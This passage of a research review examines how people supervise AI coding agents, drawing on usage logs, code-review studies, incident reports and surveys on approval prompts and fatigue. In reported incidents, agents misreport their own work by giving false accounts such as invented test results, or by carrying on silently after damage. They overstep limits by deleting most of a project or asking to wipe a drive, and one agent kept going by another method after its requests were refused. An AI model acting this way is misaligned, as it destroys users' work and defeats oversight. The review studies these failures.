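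Undo can help when nobody spots a mistake in time. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) describes a coding agent that saves each file's contents before changing it, so that one command can restore them. The undo log doesn't cover changes that people make outside the agent's tools. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* describes YoloFS, a file system that keeps snapshots and lets the agent restore them. But in Wu and colleagues' 102 tasks with a destructive tool, 35.3% of runs with YoloFS still ended in harm, mostly because the agent never restored a snapshot.

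Those 102 tasks come closest to measuring how well such checks catch a person's mistake, because in each one the user asks for a tool without knowing what it will destroy. In another 233 of the 682 tasks, the user explicitly requests something that the state of the project shows to be dangerous. But the researchers wrote all of these requests, so none came from a real user who was tired, hurried or confused about which folder they were in. Anthropic does not report how often its check for unsaved changes has kept a user from losing work.

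A company that makes a coding tool could count the destructive requests that users reverse within minutes, much as hospitals counted wrong-patient orders. If it turned on the check for unsaved changes for a random half of its users, the difference in counts between the two halves would be a first estimate of how many human mistakes the check prevents.

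## Records of how people supervise agents in daily use

Usage logs follow operators through weeks or months of their own work, with no planted errors, though they rarely record which actions were harmful.

### Why people reject plans but not prompts

Anthropic reports that Claude Code users accept 97% of approval prompts but reject 39% of the agent's plans. The company concludes that people examine plans more closely than prompts. This is probably right, and it is evidence that people don't accept whatever an agent puts in front of them.

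But a plan also gives people much more to disagree with than a request to run the tests does. A developer might reject a harmless plan because it uses the wrong library, changes too many files or makes them think of a better idea. Many of the rejected plans were presumably unwanted rather than harmful, so neither 39% nor 97% measures how often people catch harmful actions.

The 97% approval rate also comes mostly from people who still answer prompts, since those who have switched prompts off contribute nothing to it and those with many standing permissions contribute little. People who still answer prompts are probably more careful than average. Standing permissions also remove many routine requests, so the remaining requests should be riskier on average. Both effects should lower the approval rate, which makes 97% a little more worrying than it first looks.

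On the other hand, supervisors may have very few actions to refuse. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) estimates that only 0.8% of the actions agents take through its public API are irreversible. This is only a rough guide to Claude Code's prompts, because reversible actions can also do harm and the estimate depends on how a model classified each action.

### How people get round the prompts

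Settings files are better evidence of what people think of the permission prompts. According to Anthropic, as of June 2026, 49.5% of Claude Code's active command-line users had written a permission rule for shell commands by hand. Some of these rules use the feature as intended, such as one that always allows the project's tests to run, but others are workarounds. Anthropic found that 5% allow any shell command, and another 43% have rules like `Bash(python:*)`, which allows every command that starts with "python". A Python program can delete files or send them to a stranger, so such a rule allows nearly anything.

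Those two percentages may refer to all users or only to those who wrote a rule. If they refer to all users, nearly everyone who wrote a rule wrote one this broad; otherwise, about half did. Either way, the share of users with such rules was growing by roughly five percentage points every five weeks.

A quarter of interactive sessions started with prompts switched off, a setting that Anthropic describes as unsafe in most situations. The company also reports that 62% of users had at some point either used that setting or answered a shell prompt with "don't ask again". The 62% figure is weaker evidence of people's habits, because it includes anyone who chose "don't ask again" even once, months ago, and the prompt itself offers that option.

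The quarter of sessions run with prompts off may come from fewer than a quarter of users. If a tenth of users always switched prompts off, and each ran three times as many sessions as everyone else, they would account for a quarter of all sessions. Some of them may also work on a disposable machine where the agent can't damage anything important. A settings file doesn't record why someone chose a setting, so it doesn't show which users had this reason and which were tired of clicking.

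Workarounds reduce the protection that prompts give. Suppose operators who see prompts refuse 60% of harmful requests, about as many as in Yan's simulated day. If a quarter of harmful actions occur in sessions without prompts, operators stop only 45% of the total, and broad permission rules would reduce that further. Experiments in which every participant has to answer every prompt don't measure this loss.

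All these figures come from the months before August 2026, when Anthropic began making its automated check the default. They describe how people behaved when new users normally faced a series of approval prompts.

### Fewer approvals, more interruptions

An operator who no longer approves each action can still watch the agent and interrupt it. Anthropic's February study examined automatic approval and interruption among people who had started using Claude Code after 19 September 2025. People with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% for those who had reached 750 sessions.

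Interruptions also rose with experience, from about 5% of turns among people with around 10 sessions to about 9% among more experienced users. The study counts a turn as the stretch from when the agent starts work until it stops. Anthropic interprets the rise as a change in how experienced users supervise, in which they now let the agent work and step in when something needs correcting.

Interruptions could rise even if people were supervising no more closely than before, because a person who approves each action can stop the agent by answering "no", whereas a person on automatic approval can only interrupt. Experienced users may also set harder tasks, as Anthropic acknowledges, which could lead to more interruptions. The most experienced users were unusual to begin with, since anyone who reached 750 sessions within five months was running about five a day. The comparison therefore can't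 show that an ordinary user would come to behave the same way.

Anthropic used its model to group a sample of 500,000 interruptions by cause. The causes also suggest that most interruptions are about getting the work done.

| Why the person interrupted | Share |
|---|---|
| To provide missing technical context or a correction | 32% |
| The agent was slow, stuck or doing too much | 17% |
| The person had enough help to continue alone | 7% |
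| The person wanted to take the next step, such as testing | 7% |
| To change the requirements | 5% |

Some of the corrections surely prevented damage, but we can't tell from the list how many. A fall in interruptions isn't necessarily bad. Among Anthropic's employees, the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled.

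A person can practically watch most of an agent's turns, since half of them last less than about 45 seconds. By January 2026, however, one turn in a thousand lasted more than 45 minutes. Bainbridge thought a person could watch attentively for only about half an hour when very little happens, and few people are likely to try watching a turn that long.

Anthropic concludes that rules requiring a person to approve every action would create friction "without necessarily producing safety benefits". The records support the claim about friction, since so many people avoid the prompts. But the February study did not compare how much harm occurred under each style of supervision, so the records don't show whether such rules would improve safety.

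### What users object to in their own sessions

Independent records suggest that developers object to an agent's work after it finishes much more often than they interrupt it. For *SWE-chat*, Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026) collected almost 18,000 coding sessions from open-source developers who had agreed to publish their logs. In the Claude Code sessions, developers interrupted between 3.5% and 5.2% of turns, depending on how much of the code the agent wrote. In about 46% of prompts, developers corrected the agent, rejected its work or reported that something had failed.

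Developers objected about as often in sessions where the agent wrote more than 99% of the committed code (code saved to the project) as in sessions where they wrote some of it themselves. So developers who hand over nearly all the coding still check at least some of the results.

People who supervise agents may not be checking the right things. Baumann and colleagues ran a security scanner on the code before and after each commit and counted the new vulnerabilities it flagged.

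| Who wrote the committed code | New vulnerabilities per 1,000 lines |
|---|---|
| The person | 0.12 |
| The person and the agent | 0.15 |
| The agent, almost entirely | 0.47 |

Security flaws are usually harder to notice than a broken button, so developers can object to half of an agent's work and still accept many faults they never see, much like the programmers who missed silent defects in the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues. The comparison doesn't prove that closer supervision would have prevented the flaws, because people may leave different kinds of project to the agent.

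These developers also chose to make their sessions public, so they are probably more enthusiastic about the technology than most, and perhaps more careful too. A language model classified which prompts were objections. Its classifications may be accurate enough to estimate an average, but they can't be used to determine whether an objection was justified.

Anthropic found that Claude Code asks for clarification more often than people interrupt it, particularly on complex tasks. In the published sessions, however, it asked in only about 3% of turns, less often than people interrupted it. The users, dates and counting methods differ, so it is hard to tell which result is more typical. If agents rarely ask, supervision depends more on people noticing problems.

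### Seven months of reviewing agents' code

Approval queues leave better long-term records than prompts because open-source projects keep their reviews public. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) studied 11,429 reviews by 400 people, each of whom had reviewed at least ten pull requests from coding agents on GitHub between January and July 2025. The researchers compared the earlier half of each person's reviews with the later half.

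Approvals rose from 30.1% of reviews to 36.8%. Both figures are far below the 97% for approval prompts, partly because reviewers on GitHub can leave comments without approving or refusing, as they did in more than half of these reviews. Among individual reviewers, 52% became more approving, 28% became less approving and 20% didn't change.

Yu and colleagues also put each person's reviews in order and divided them into ten equal groups, which makes the change easier to see.

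| | First tenth of reviews | Last tenth of reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Approved | 27.9% | 42.4% |
| Changes requested | 11.2% | 5.6% |
| Inline comments per review | 1.01 | 0.79 |
| Words of inline comment per review | 18.6 | 13.5 |

Inline comments, which reviewers attach to particular lines of code, fell by 22%. The median time from opening a pull request to its review grew from 3.9 hours in the earlier half to 13.5 hours in the later half.

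To check whether reviewers were becoming more lenient in general, the researchers collected 11,415 reviews of human-written changes in the same repositories. In January, reviewers approved 37.8% of human-written changes and 30.7% of agents' changes. By June, approval of human-written changes had fallen to 29.1%, about 10 points below the rate for agents' changes.

A general rise in leniency therefore seems unlikely, but the fall in approval of human-written code is less certain than the rise for agents' code. *Beyond Lexical Metrics* (Yu, Liu and Zhang, 2026), a follow-up on the same data, reports no clear trend in approval of human-written changes. The comparison also covers whole groups of reviewers rather than tracking individuals, because only 26 people had enough reviews in both periods.

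### Habituation, justified trust or backlog

Reviewers may have become habituated and stopped looking closely. They may have correctly learned that the agents' code deserved more trust. Or the queue may have grown until they approved changes just to keep up. Yu and colleagues think habituation under a growing workload fits best, but they don't claim to have ruled out the other explanations.

Reviewers whose approval rate rose by more than 10 points wrote 0.48 fewer inline comments per review, while those whose approval rate stayed about the same wrote no fewer. The study's main argument is that this drop reflects less thorough inspection and not just greater trust, since reviewers who had only become more trusting would have approved more changes but inspected them just as thoroughly.

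The fall in comments is weaker evidence of declining attention than it seems, because reviewers usually have less to say about changes they approve. If approving reviews contained no inline comments and the average for other reviews stayed constant, the rise in approvals from 27.9% to 42.4% would reduce the overall average from 1.01 comments per review to 0.81, which is nearly the whole fall. Approving reviews sometimes contain comments, so the actual effect of the rise in approvals is smaller. But better code would also lead to more approvals and fewer comments, without anyone paying less attention.

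The follow-up gives another reason to doubt that reviewers became habituated. Yu, Liu and Zhang examined 10,104 inline comments and found no decline in length, vocabulary or technical detail, although reviewers wrote fewer comments. The average comment was 17.6 words long in the first tenth of reviews and 17.5 in the last. These results don't rule out habituation, because someone might skim most of a change and still comment properly on the one part they read.

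The follow-up found that each person's later comments differed in content from their earlier ones by more than chance would explain. The changes had no common direction, and they may have occurred only because people had moved to different parts of the code.

Justified trust is a serious possibility because the companies updated their agents during those seven months. Yu and colleagues point out that the typical pull request didn't get smaller, but pull requests can contain fewer mistakes without getting smaller. They also found that approval tracked a reviewer's experience more closely than the calendar date. But each reviewer gains experience as time passes, so a statistical model can't separate the two very reliably.

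People who reviewed several agents became more approving of most of them by similar amounts. This does little to explain why approval rose, because the reviewers may have changed or the agents may all have been improving at once.

A backlog would explain the longer waits, but the records show only when a reviewer responded, not how long they spent reading. A 13-hour wait may include five minutes of review or an hour. Longer waits had no clear relationship with approval, though one might expect them to lead to more approvals if a crowded queue were pushing people to say yes.

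Data on code quality could distinguish between these explanations. If the share of changes that deserved approval rose by seven points, an equally careful reviewer's approval rate would rise by about as much. If that share didn't rise, reviewers were approving changes they would once have questioned. Researchers could look for later bug fixes and reversals in the changes that each person approved early and late. Neither study did this, so the rise in approvals could mean either worse supervision or better agents.

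### More changes get a review

Even the broad trend depends on what researchers count. In *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026) checked whether any person had reviewed the agent-written changes that projects accepted. In mid-2025, more than half had no human review. By early 2026, that share had fallen close to 14%, the usual level for human-written changes.

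Agarwal and colleagues say this is the opposite of the habituation Yu and colleagues reported, but both results can be true. People may review more changes while paying less attention to each one, and review coverage rose mostly after the period Yu and colleagues studied.

Reviews also aren't always independent. The developer who set the agent to work was the only person to examine 40.1% of agents' pull requests, whereas 21.5% of human-written ones had no independent review. Independent review can look more common for agents' code than for human-written code if that developer counts as a reviewer, but it looks less common if the developer counts as the author. Counting the developer as the author seems fairer to a project that wants a fresh opinion, though the developer didn't write the code and may be the person who best understands what it should do.

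### Reports of damaged files

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* analyses 290 public reports of problems with how agents handle files, mostly from GitHub, dating from February 2024 to March 2026. Of these, 158 describe actual harm to somebody, 49 demonstrate an attack, and 83 describe a weakness that had not yet hurt anyone.

The researchers assigned each report one or more causes. The model that chose the action was a cause in 168 reports, and the software around it in 218. The user's review was a cause in 105. In 80 of those, the user had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the prompt didn't give the user enough information to judge the action. (Some reports had both problems.)

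Among the reports that said whether the user could recover, 40% described files or secrets that the user could not get back. Where the agent's reaction was known, it carried on as if nothing had happened in 68% of cases and gave a false account of events, such as invented test results, in another 11%. An operator who relies on the agent's own summary would miss these cases.

Some reports describe people turning off safeguards that get in their way. One user of Cursor, another coding agent, switched off its deletion protection so that it could remove duplicate files, and Cursor later deleted 90% of the project. When a sandbox keeps blocking legitimate work, the software repeatedly prompts people to let it run commands outside the sandbox, and they may eventually turn the sandbox off.

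We can't tell from the reports how much automatic approval raises the risk, because nobody knows what share of sessions ran on it across the 13 products in the collection. The 80 reports involving automatic approval make up 28% of the total. If automatic approval made no difference, that would be only slightly more than expected if a quarter of all sessions used it, but more than five times what was expected if a twentieth did.

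The collection also contains few successes, because people seldom post about a prompt they read and refused. The researchers left out cases in which the user had explicitly asked for the destructive action, which makes sense in a study of agents' misbehaviour but removes most of the cases that could show whether a prompt helps people catch their own mistakes.

### Asking about effects instead of commands

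*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* proposes asking fewer questions and making most actions reversible. Its file system, YoloFS, keeps snapshots, shows the agent what each command changed, and holds every change as provisional. At the end, the user sees the combined changes and decides whether to keep them, which the agent can't do itself.

Some actions can't be undone, such as reading a password and sending it elsewhere. YoloFS therefore prompts the user when a program tries to open a sensitive file. If an agent builds a project and a hidden script tries to read the user's private login key, the user decides whether to allow access to that key. This is much easier than deciding whether to allow the build command. The user's answer can also become a rule for future requests.

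The researchers tested YoloFS on 11 tasks with hidden side effects. The agent noticed and reversed the damage in eight. In the other three, the agent took the changes to be part of the task, but they remained provisional, so a user could still have rejected them. On 112 routine tasks, the agent succeeded 99% of the time, the same rate as without YoloFS, and interrupted the user less.

The number of questions in those results is encouraging, but the user still has to notice three bad changes in a list that may also contain hundreds of good ones. Experiments with finished work suggest that people often miss such things. Still, the user here has at least one more chance to see a bad change, along with its actual effect on the files, whereas a change missed in a prompt takes effect at once.

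### Supervising an AI that talks to customers

The best evidence from outside programming is a randomized experiment in ordinary work. In *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) studied 647 customer-service workers at Taobao, Alibaba's Chinese online marketplace, and 680,676 of their chats. For 17 days in August 2024, 302 of the workers supervised an AI agent that handled some standard enquiries, while also answering other customers themselves. The other 345 handled every chat without the agent.

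Supervisors could watch a chat and take over at any time, but they didn't approve each message. Separate software also monitored the agent and called them in when it detected trouble. A supervisor who took over a chat stayed with it until the end.

Across all chats, the new arrangement reduced the average duration by about 3%, with no clear change in customers' ratings or in how often they came back with the same problem. Chats suitable for the AI became about 15% shorter, but their ratings fell by 0.41 points on a five-point scale. (The paper gives 16.8% because it reads a logarithmic estimate directly as a percentage. The durations here are converted.)

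Wang and colleagues then compared each kind of AI chat with similar chats that workers in the other group had handled alone.

| What happened in the AI chat | Share of AI chats | Duration | Customers who came back | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software called the worker in for a technical problem | 44% | 21% longer | No clear change | No clear change |
| Software called the worker in for an upset customer | 9% | 50% longer | 6 points more | 0.93 lower |
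| The worker took over unprompted | 12% | 10% longer | 3 points fewer, possibly chance | 0.52 lower |
| The AI finished alone | 35% | 48% shorter | No clear change | 0.86 lower |

Workers did well when they took over chats after technical failures, though this took them longer than handling the whole chat would have. They did much worse when they took over chats with upset customers. In those chats they sent an average of 8.9 messages after taking over, compared with about 10 in other takeovers, and were less active in asking questions and offering solutions. In Tuck School of Business' *Even With Humans in the Loop, Agentic AI Systems Struggle*, Lauren Xiaoyuan Lu, one of the researchers, attributes this to learned helplessness, saying that workers try less because they know an angry customer is hard to win back.

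That may be part of it, but a difference of one message is fairly small. The comparison is also unfair to the supervisors. The software picked out these AI chats because the customer was already upset, while many customers in the matched chats never became upset. Some of the lower ratings would therefore have appeared however hard the workers tried.

Wang and colleagues argue that early intervention is key, because workers who took over unprompted usually did so before the customer had become very frustrated. This is plausible and matches the argument for checkpoints early in a task. However, nobody randomly assigned when workers took over, so they may have chosen the chats they thought they could save. Only 19% of takeovers were the worker's own idea, and the software prompted the rest.

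Supervising the AI slightly improved the chats that workers handled themselves. Ratings rose by 0.09 points and the average duration fell by nearly 2%. Workers switched away from these chats slightly less often and spent six seconds less on other things during each one. The researchers think the AI took over some of the workload and left people with more attention for the customers who needed them. Pay may also have contributed, because a quality bonus applied to these chats but apparently not to the ones suitable for the AI.

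The workload was light compared with that of people who run coding agents all day. The AI handled 11,069 chats, or about 37 per supervisor over 17 days, so the experiment can't show what happens when supervision fills most of a shift. Wang and colleagues suggest that full-time supervisors might spot trouble sooner but could gradually lose touch with ordinary customer problems. They would also spend their days with customers the AI had already annoyed, and Lu doubts that many workers would want that job.

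## Surveys and interviews with people who supervise agents

Usage records show what people clicked, but not why, or how tired they were. Researchers have to ask the operators, who don't always know how closely they were paying attention. In the surveys and interviews so far, many operators found supervision demanding, and a third of one sample had become less careful with approval prompts. Many still wanted the agent to ask for approval, at least before actions that worried them.

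### How people say they handle approval prompts

For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners between June and August 2026, then surveyed 115 practitioners about the patterns from the interviews. The 107 who may have seen agents ask for permission answered the questions about permission prompts.

| What people said | Share of the 107 |
|---|---|
| They look harder at requests to write, delete or gain more privileges | 76.6% |
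| They look harder at unexpected requests | 63.6% |
| They read requests carefully | 47.7% |
| They skim requests | 33.6% |
| They have become less careful over time | 33.6% |
| They refuse blanket permission and want to be asked each time | 22.4% |
| They approve by default | 20.6% |

Checking deletions closely and skimming other requests is a sensible way to use limited attention, as long as dangerous requests are easy to recognise. But a build command that also deletes files doesn't look like a deletion, so someone who sorts requests this way could easily skim it.

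The answers also depend on the wording. Fewer than half the respondents said they read requests carefully, but 70.1% said they pay close attention to permissions. So more than a fifth claimed close attention without claiming careful reading. Salerno and colleagues suspect that the share who have become less careful is higher than 33.6%, because that figure is self-reported.

None of this conflicts with the very high approval rates in Claude Code's usage records, since careful readers also accept harmless requests.

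Familiarity was the main reason people gave for paying less attention. One interviewee worried about permissions at first, but "stopped caring" after seeing many similar requests. Deadlines were another reason. A developer with three hours to deliver something described testing the result and shipping it without reading anything. Another, however, had become more cautious after reading "horror stories" about agents.

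### People can find a prompt tiring and still want it

One of the interviewees reads each request and approves it by hand, which "really is exhausting". An agent once asked this person for permission to delete the computer's entire C drive, a request they might never have seen if they had given it blanket permission. Now, when an agent asks to delete something, the interviewee asks why, and if the reason is good, they prefer to delete it themselves.

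However, approval prompts gave this person less control than they expected. During a debugging session they refused several requests, and the agent then stopped asking and continued with a different method. They couldn't tell whether the new method was consistent with what they had refused. Refusing a request stops only that action, but the operator may have meant to rule out the whole approach.

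The survey doesn't show how many of the 22.4% who wanted to be asked each time also found the prompts tiring. Of all respondents, 56.1% wanted finer control over what agents can do or access, and 57.9% wanted a lasting record of what agents had done. Either could reduce the need for constant watching without leaving agents unchecked.

*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026), a larger survey of 203 developers conducted in August and September 2026, gives a better idea of when people want an agent to consult them. Of the respondents, 65% wanted the agent to check in before changing critical, production or security-sensitive code, and 57% wanted it to pause when its instructions were ambiguous. Developers stepped in more often because the agent had misunderstood the task (65%) than because it was about to run a risky command (34%). Many of the interruptions they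 want are therefore questions about what they meant, which an approval prompt for a single command doesn't cover.

People differ a good deal in how much freedom they give an agent. In the same survey, differences between developers explained about 28% of the variation in autonomy ratings, while differences between activities, such as testing or security work, explained only 2%. This suggests that a person's habits matter more than the kind of work, so the same number of prompts may reassure one developer and annoy another.

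### Careful with code, less careful with actions

Developers who check an agent's code closely do not necessarily check its actions. Wu and colleagues asked how often people approved seven kinds of action without close review. The share who often did so ranged from 21% for reading passwords and other sensitive files to 36% for using the internet or outside services, and 64% often approved at least one kind without close review.

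Among developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% approved some actions without much thought, compared with 67% of the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Code review may not catch the harm from such an approval, since a deleted folder or a leaked password may leave no trace in the finished code. However, Wu and colleagues treat this kind of approval as a habit rather than a mistake. It can be reasonable for a familiar, low-risk action, and somebody who does it only for web access still counts towards the 64%.

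Of the developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved at least one kind of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. The gap remained after adjustment for how often and how long people had used agents. Perhaps people who approve actions freely run into more problems and so know of more, but a survey taken at one time can't show which came first.

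Developers who inspected the line-by-line changes to the code were less likely to allow four kinds of risky action, including destructive commands. Wu and colleagues suggest that seeing these changes gives people something concrete to check. But people who inspect changes may simply be more thorough.

A newer problem with online surveys is that software can fill them in. Wu and colleagues kept only 203 of 583 submissions, mostly because the others arrived implausibly fast. One rejected answer began, "A strong survey response would be:", which suggests that software wrote it.

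### Four kinds of oversight work

Approving actions is only a small part of supervising an agent. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* and found four kinds of oversight work, each with its own difficulties.

| Kind of work | What developers do | What makes it difficult |
|---|---|---|
| Limits set beforehand | Write standing instructions and list things the agent may not do | They know little about how the agent works, and it doesn't always obey |
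| Joint planning | Draft a plan with the agent and divide the task into small pieces | They can't tell how much detail it needs, and leave out what seems obvious |
| Live monitoring | Watch the agent's log and stop it if necessary | Its explanations can be confidently wrong, and correcting it midway often fails |
| Later review | Read and test the finished code | They didn't write the code, and each correction means reviewing it again |

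The researchers asked what people did before, during and after the agent's work, so the four categories partly reflect the questions.

Joint planning took effort, but developers did it to avoid repairs later. Several split tasks into pieces small enough to test separately, and one wrote the core of the code themselves when the agent's plan repeatedly failed to address the problem. They talked most about review. One developer spent a long time changing a font size because they first had to understand the agent's code.

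Hardly any of Dhanorkar and colleagues' interviewees watched the agent live, perhaps because they gave it small tasks that finished quickly. But 57% of Wu and colleagues' respondents said they watched the agent's output and intervened when needed. The interviews took place in July and August 2025, a year before the survey, so practice may have changed. It is also easier to tick a box about watching than to describe in an interview what one watched for.

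Developers used four shortcuts when they reviewed finished work:

- They judged the work by the agent's plan, assuming that the agent had followed it.
- They took passing tests as proof that the code was correct.
- They skimmed the code, the agent's reasons and its summaries for anything odd.
- They trusted the agent when they didn't know the subject themselves.

Dhanorkar and colleagues regard these as necessary adaptations rather than laziness, since nobody can read everything an agent produces. But all four can fail when work that looks right contains a mistake, like the silent defects that people confidently missed in Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment.

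Trusting the agent on unfamiliar subjects seems the riskiest shortcut, because people rely on it most where they are least able to check its work. One developer released a feature in a programming language they hadn't known a month earlier. They had reviewed every line, but only to see that it "looked legit". Another gave two agents the same prompt and felt more confident if their answers agreed. This helps catch random errors, but is less useful if both agents tend to make the same mistake.

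People also reviewed code more carefully when more was at stake. One developer working on part of a larger system read every line, because colleagues would make decisions based on how the code worked. Another let the agent "run wild" on prototypes.

The 17 developers were experienced, and 12 of them worked at Microsoft, as the researchers did. The developers' working methods may not be typical, but less experienced people would probably find the same work harder.

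Park, Arvi and colleagues (2026), in *The Work Behind Delegation*, watched 19 developers work on their own projects for about 40 minutes each, then asked them to draw how they supervised the agent. They found that waiting was a separate stage of supervision, which the interviews had missed. While waiting, some developers supervised other agents or planned the next task, and one said they sometimes just watched YouTube. An approval prompt that arrives during this stage interrupts something else, and the operator has to remember what the agent was doing before they can judge the request.

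### Mental fatigue among people who use AI at work

The most widely reported figures on fatigue come from a survey of US workers in general. Bedard, Kropp and colleagues (2026), in *When Using AI Leads to "Brain Fry"*, surveyed 1,488 people at large companies for the management consultancy Boston Consulting Group. Of those who used AI, 14% said they had felt mental fatigue from excessive use or oversight of AI tools, according to Axios' *AI overuse could spark "brain fry," new research finds* (2026).

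Respondents could answer yes if they had felt this even once. The question also combined using AI with overseeing it, and it required people to identify the cause of their own tiredness, which is difficult.

Rogelberg (2026), in *'AI brain fry' is real*, reports that people whose work with AI required a lot of oversight expended 14% more mental effort and reported 12% more mental fatigue and 19% more information overload. Such oversight included reading and interpreting text that a language model had written, which is rather different from deciding whether a command may run.

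People who reported the fatigue also reported making more mistakes. According to Search Engine Journal, they scored 11% higher on minor errors and 39% higher on major ones. These percentages compare scores, not the number of errors. On a scale from 1 to 5, for instance, a rise in the average from 1.3 to 1.8 would be an increase of about 39% but wouldn't necessarily mean 39% more errors.

If overseeing AI causes these mistakes, friction could do harm that tests of approval prompts don't measure. For example, an operator might refuse a dangerous command but then, worn out, send the wrong file to a customer. The survey can't establish that overseeing AI causes mistakes, since people in complicated jobs may oversee more AI and also make more mistakes for other reasons. Tired people may also remember their mistakes better or judge them more harshly. In the randomized experiment at Taobao, workers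 who supervised an AI agent did slightly better in the chats they handled themselves, although they supervised only a couple of AI chats a day.

In the BCG survey, people who used AI to replace routine or repetitive tasks had burnout scores 15% lower, but their mental fatigue was no lower. Axios reports that such use can reduce "brain fry" itself, whereas Search Engine Journal's more detailed account limits the benefit to burnout. The researchers say burnout is mainly emotional exhaustion, while this fatigue comes from straining attention and working memory. An operator could therefore be less burned out but still too tired to read requests properly.

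BCG advises companies on adopting AI, and the remedies Bedard recommends, such as redesigned roles and training, are close to what consultancies sell, which is a reason to treat them with caution. But because BCG promotes AI, it has no obvious reason to exaggerate the fatigue. In its own summary, it claims only that AI tools "may be causing" the exhaustion.

### Why nobody knows what the prompts themselves cost

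Wu and colleagues come closest to separating prompts from the rest of the work. They asked people to rate how demanding they found ten supervision activities, one of which was handling approval requests and other interruptions. People who found this more demanding were more likely to say they sometimes approved code they didn't fully understand. But the correlation was weak (0.22, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one), and the question didn't separate prompts from other interruptions. Overwork could also explain the correlation, because people with too much work may find every activity demanding and approve code without taking the time to understand it.

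The activities that most people found very demanding were understanding code they hadn't written (59%), tracking changes across files and sessions (58%), and dealing with uncertainty about whether the output was right (57%). These demands would all remain without the prompts, and might grow, because the operator would know less about what the agent had done. Supervision can also be tiring without adding to the total work. Half of the respondents said that agents reduced their workload but also found at least five of the ten activities very demanding.

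People in the same survey may also have faced very different numbers of approval prompts. Four-fifths of Wu and colleagues' respondents used Claude Code, and they took the survey just as Anthropic was making its automated check the default, so some may have been answering prompts all day while others saw hardly any. Salerno and colleagues excluded people who had never noticed a permission request, which probably removed some who had switched prompts off from the start. In the BCG survey, overseeing AI could mean checking a spreadsheet or a marketing text, with no approval prompts.

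Surveys also miss lapses that people never noticed. Before their experiment, Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed 12 regular AI users about times when they had accepted an AI's work without much thought. Some had knowingly decided not to check, and one called it a problem of discipline, not awareness. Others realised only afterwards, for example when an AI cited an article that didn't exist. People can report the checks they chose to skip much more reliably than those they did inattentively.

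A diary study would deal with some of these problems. Operators would answer a few short questions during the day about how tired they were and whether they had made any mistakes, while software recorded how many prompts they answered and how much code they reviewed. Researchers could then compare the same person's tiredness on days with 10 prompts and days with 80, so differences between people would matter much less. A similar method has already worked on a small scale. For *TrustmeWatcher* (2026), 17 office workers periodically reported how they felt, while software recorded their computer activity, typically over 18 workdays.

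But a day with 80 prompts is probably also a day with more code, more mistakes and a nearer deadline. To isolate the effect of the prompts, researchers would have to change only the prompts. In a before-and-after study, operators could do their ordinary work for two weeks while approving every command and for two weeks with an automated check. Half of the group should go in the opposite order, because otherwise an update to the agent halfway through could look like an effect of the prompts. The logs would show whether people spent the time they saved on reading code or on starting another agent. Researchers could also count the changes that operators later reversed, instead of relying on operators' memory of errors.

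People in long-running studies don't always respond. *Factors Impacting Developer Efficiency* (2026) followed 27 people for about four months, and between 13 and 25 of them answered each week. If people skip the questions when they are busiest, a diary study will understate how tiring the worst days are. Each question also interrupts the operator, so it would be better to ask after the agent has finished a task than while the operator is deciding whether to let it continue.

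## Company reports on adding and removing approvals

Operators can describe how tiring supervision is, but their employers usually decide how much of it they do. Companies have recently both added and removed approvals. Amazon reportedly added reviewers for its most important retail systems in March 2026, while several of Anthropic's customers stopped asking their engineers to approve each command. Most of the survey evidence on approvals is older and comes from software teams that had no agents.

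### Approval boards before agents

Many large organisations send software changes to a change approval board, a group of managers and specialists from outside the team that wrote the change. DORA, a research programme that joined Google Cloud in 2018, has compared this with peer review, in which a colleague examines the change while the team is still working on it. By 2019 the programme had six years of data from more than 31,000 professionals, according to TechBeacon.

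In *Accelerate* (2018), Nicole Forsgren, Jez Humble and Gene Kim analysed surveys from 2014 to 2017. They report, in a passage quoted in Octopus Deploy's *Change Advisory Boards Don't Work*, that teams with outside approval released less often and recovered from failures more slowly. These teams' change fail rate, the share of releases that need immediate repair, was no better. DORA's 2019 report, quoted by Redgate, also found no evidence that formal approval lowers this rate. It found support for the idea that approval could raise the rate, because teams waiting for approval save up their changes and release them in larger, riskier batches.

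DORA suggests that approval board members are often too far from a change to understand its effects, and that sending every change through the same process leaves too little attention for the risky ones. It recommends peer review backed by automated tests. It also warns companies against responding to outages with more approvals, because the delays lead to larger batches of changes, which lead to more outages.

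A separate survey, Forrester's *The New Change Management*, similarly found no correlation between sending all changes to a review board and either the failure rate or system availability. But good change management in general was associated with much better availability, so the problem may be reviewing every change rather than review itself.

Surveys like these can't show that boards are useless. A company with fragile systems may set up a board because it has so many failures, which would hide any good the board did. The change fail rate is also a poor measure of what a board catches, because it counts failed releases rather than bad changes.

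If 2% of changes cause a failure, a release containing 5 changes fails about 10% of the time and one containing 20 fails about 33% of the time, even though the code is no worse. If a board's delays led a team to release 20 changes at a time instead of 5, the board would have to stop about three-quarters of the bad changes just to keep the fail rate at 10%. A survey would then show no benefit, even though the team had only a quarter as many failed releases. The delay might still outweigh that benefit, and large releases are harder to repair.

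High approval rates are as hard to interpret for boards as for approval prompts. According to sysdesign-wiki, a collection of notes on software design, the UK's Financial Conduct Authority found that boards approved over 90% of the major changes they reviewed, and that some firms' boards refused none in 2019. Sysdesign-wiki concludes that such a board isn't a filter. That may be right, but teams may also prepare a change more carefully, or drop it, when they know a board will review it.

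### What DORA has found about work with AI

DORA's 2024 survey associated AI use with slower and less stable software delivery. DORA's *State of AI-assisted Software Development* (2025) surveyed nearly 5,000 technology professionals. Those with higher AI adoption reported that their teams delivered more changes but still had more failed releases and unplanned repairs.

They reported about the same amount of friction as other people. DORA uses the word for anything that hinders a person's work, including slow systems and outdated documentation, so its measure covers much more than approvals. The researchers suggest that AI moves effort from writing code to deciding and verifying, which would leave the total roughly unchanged. The survey didn't test this explanation.

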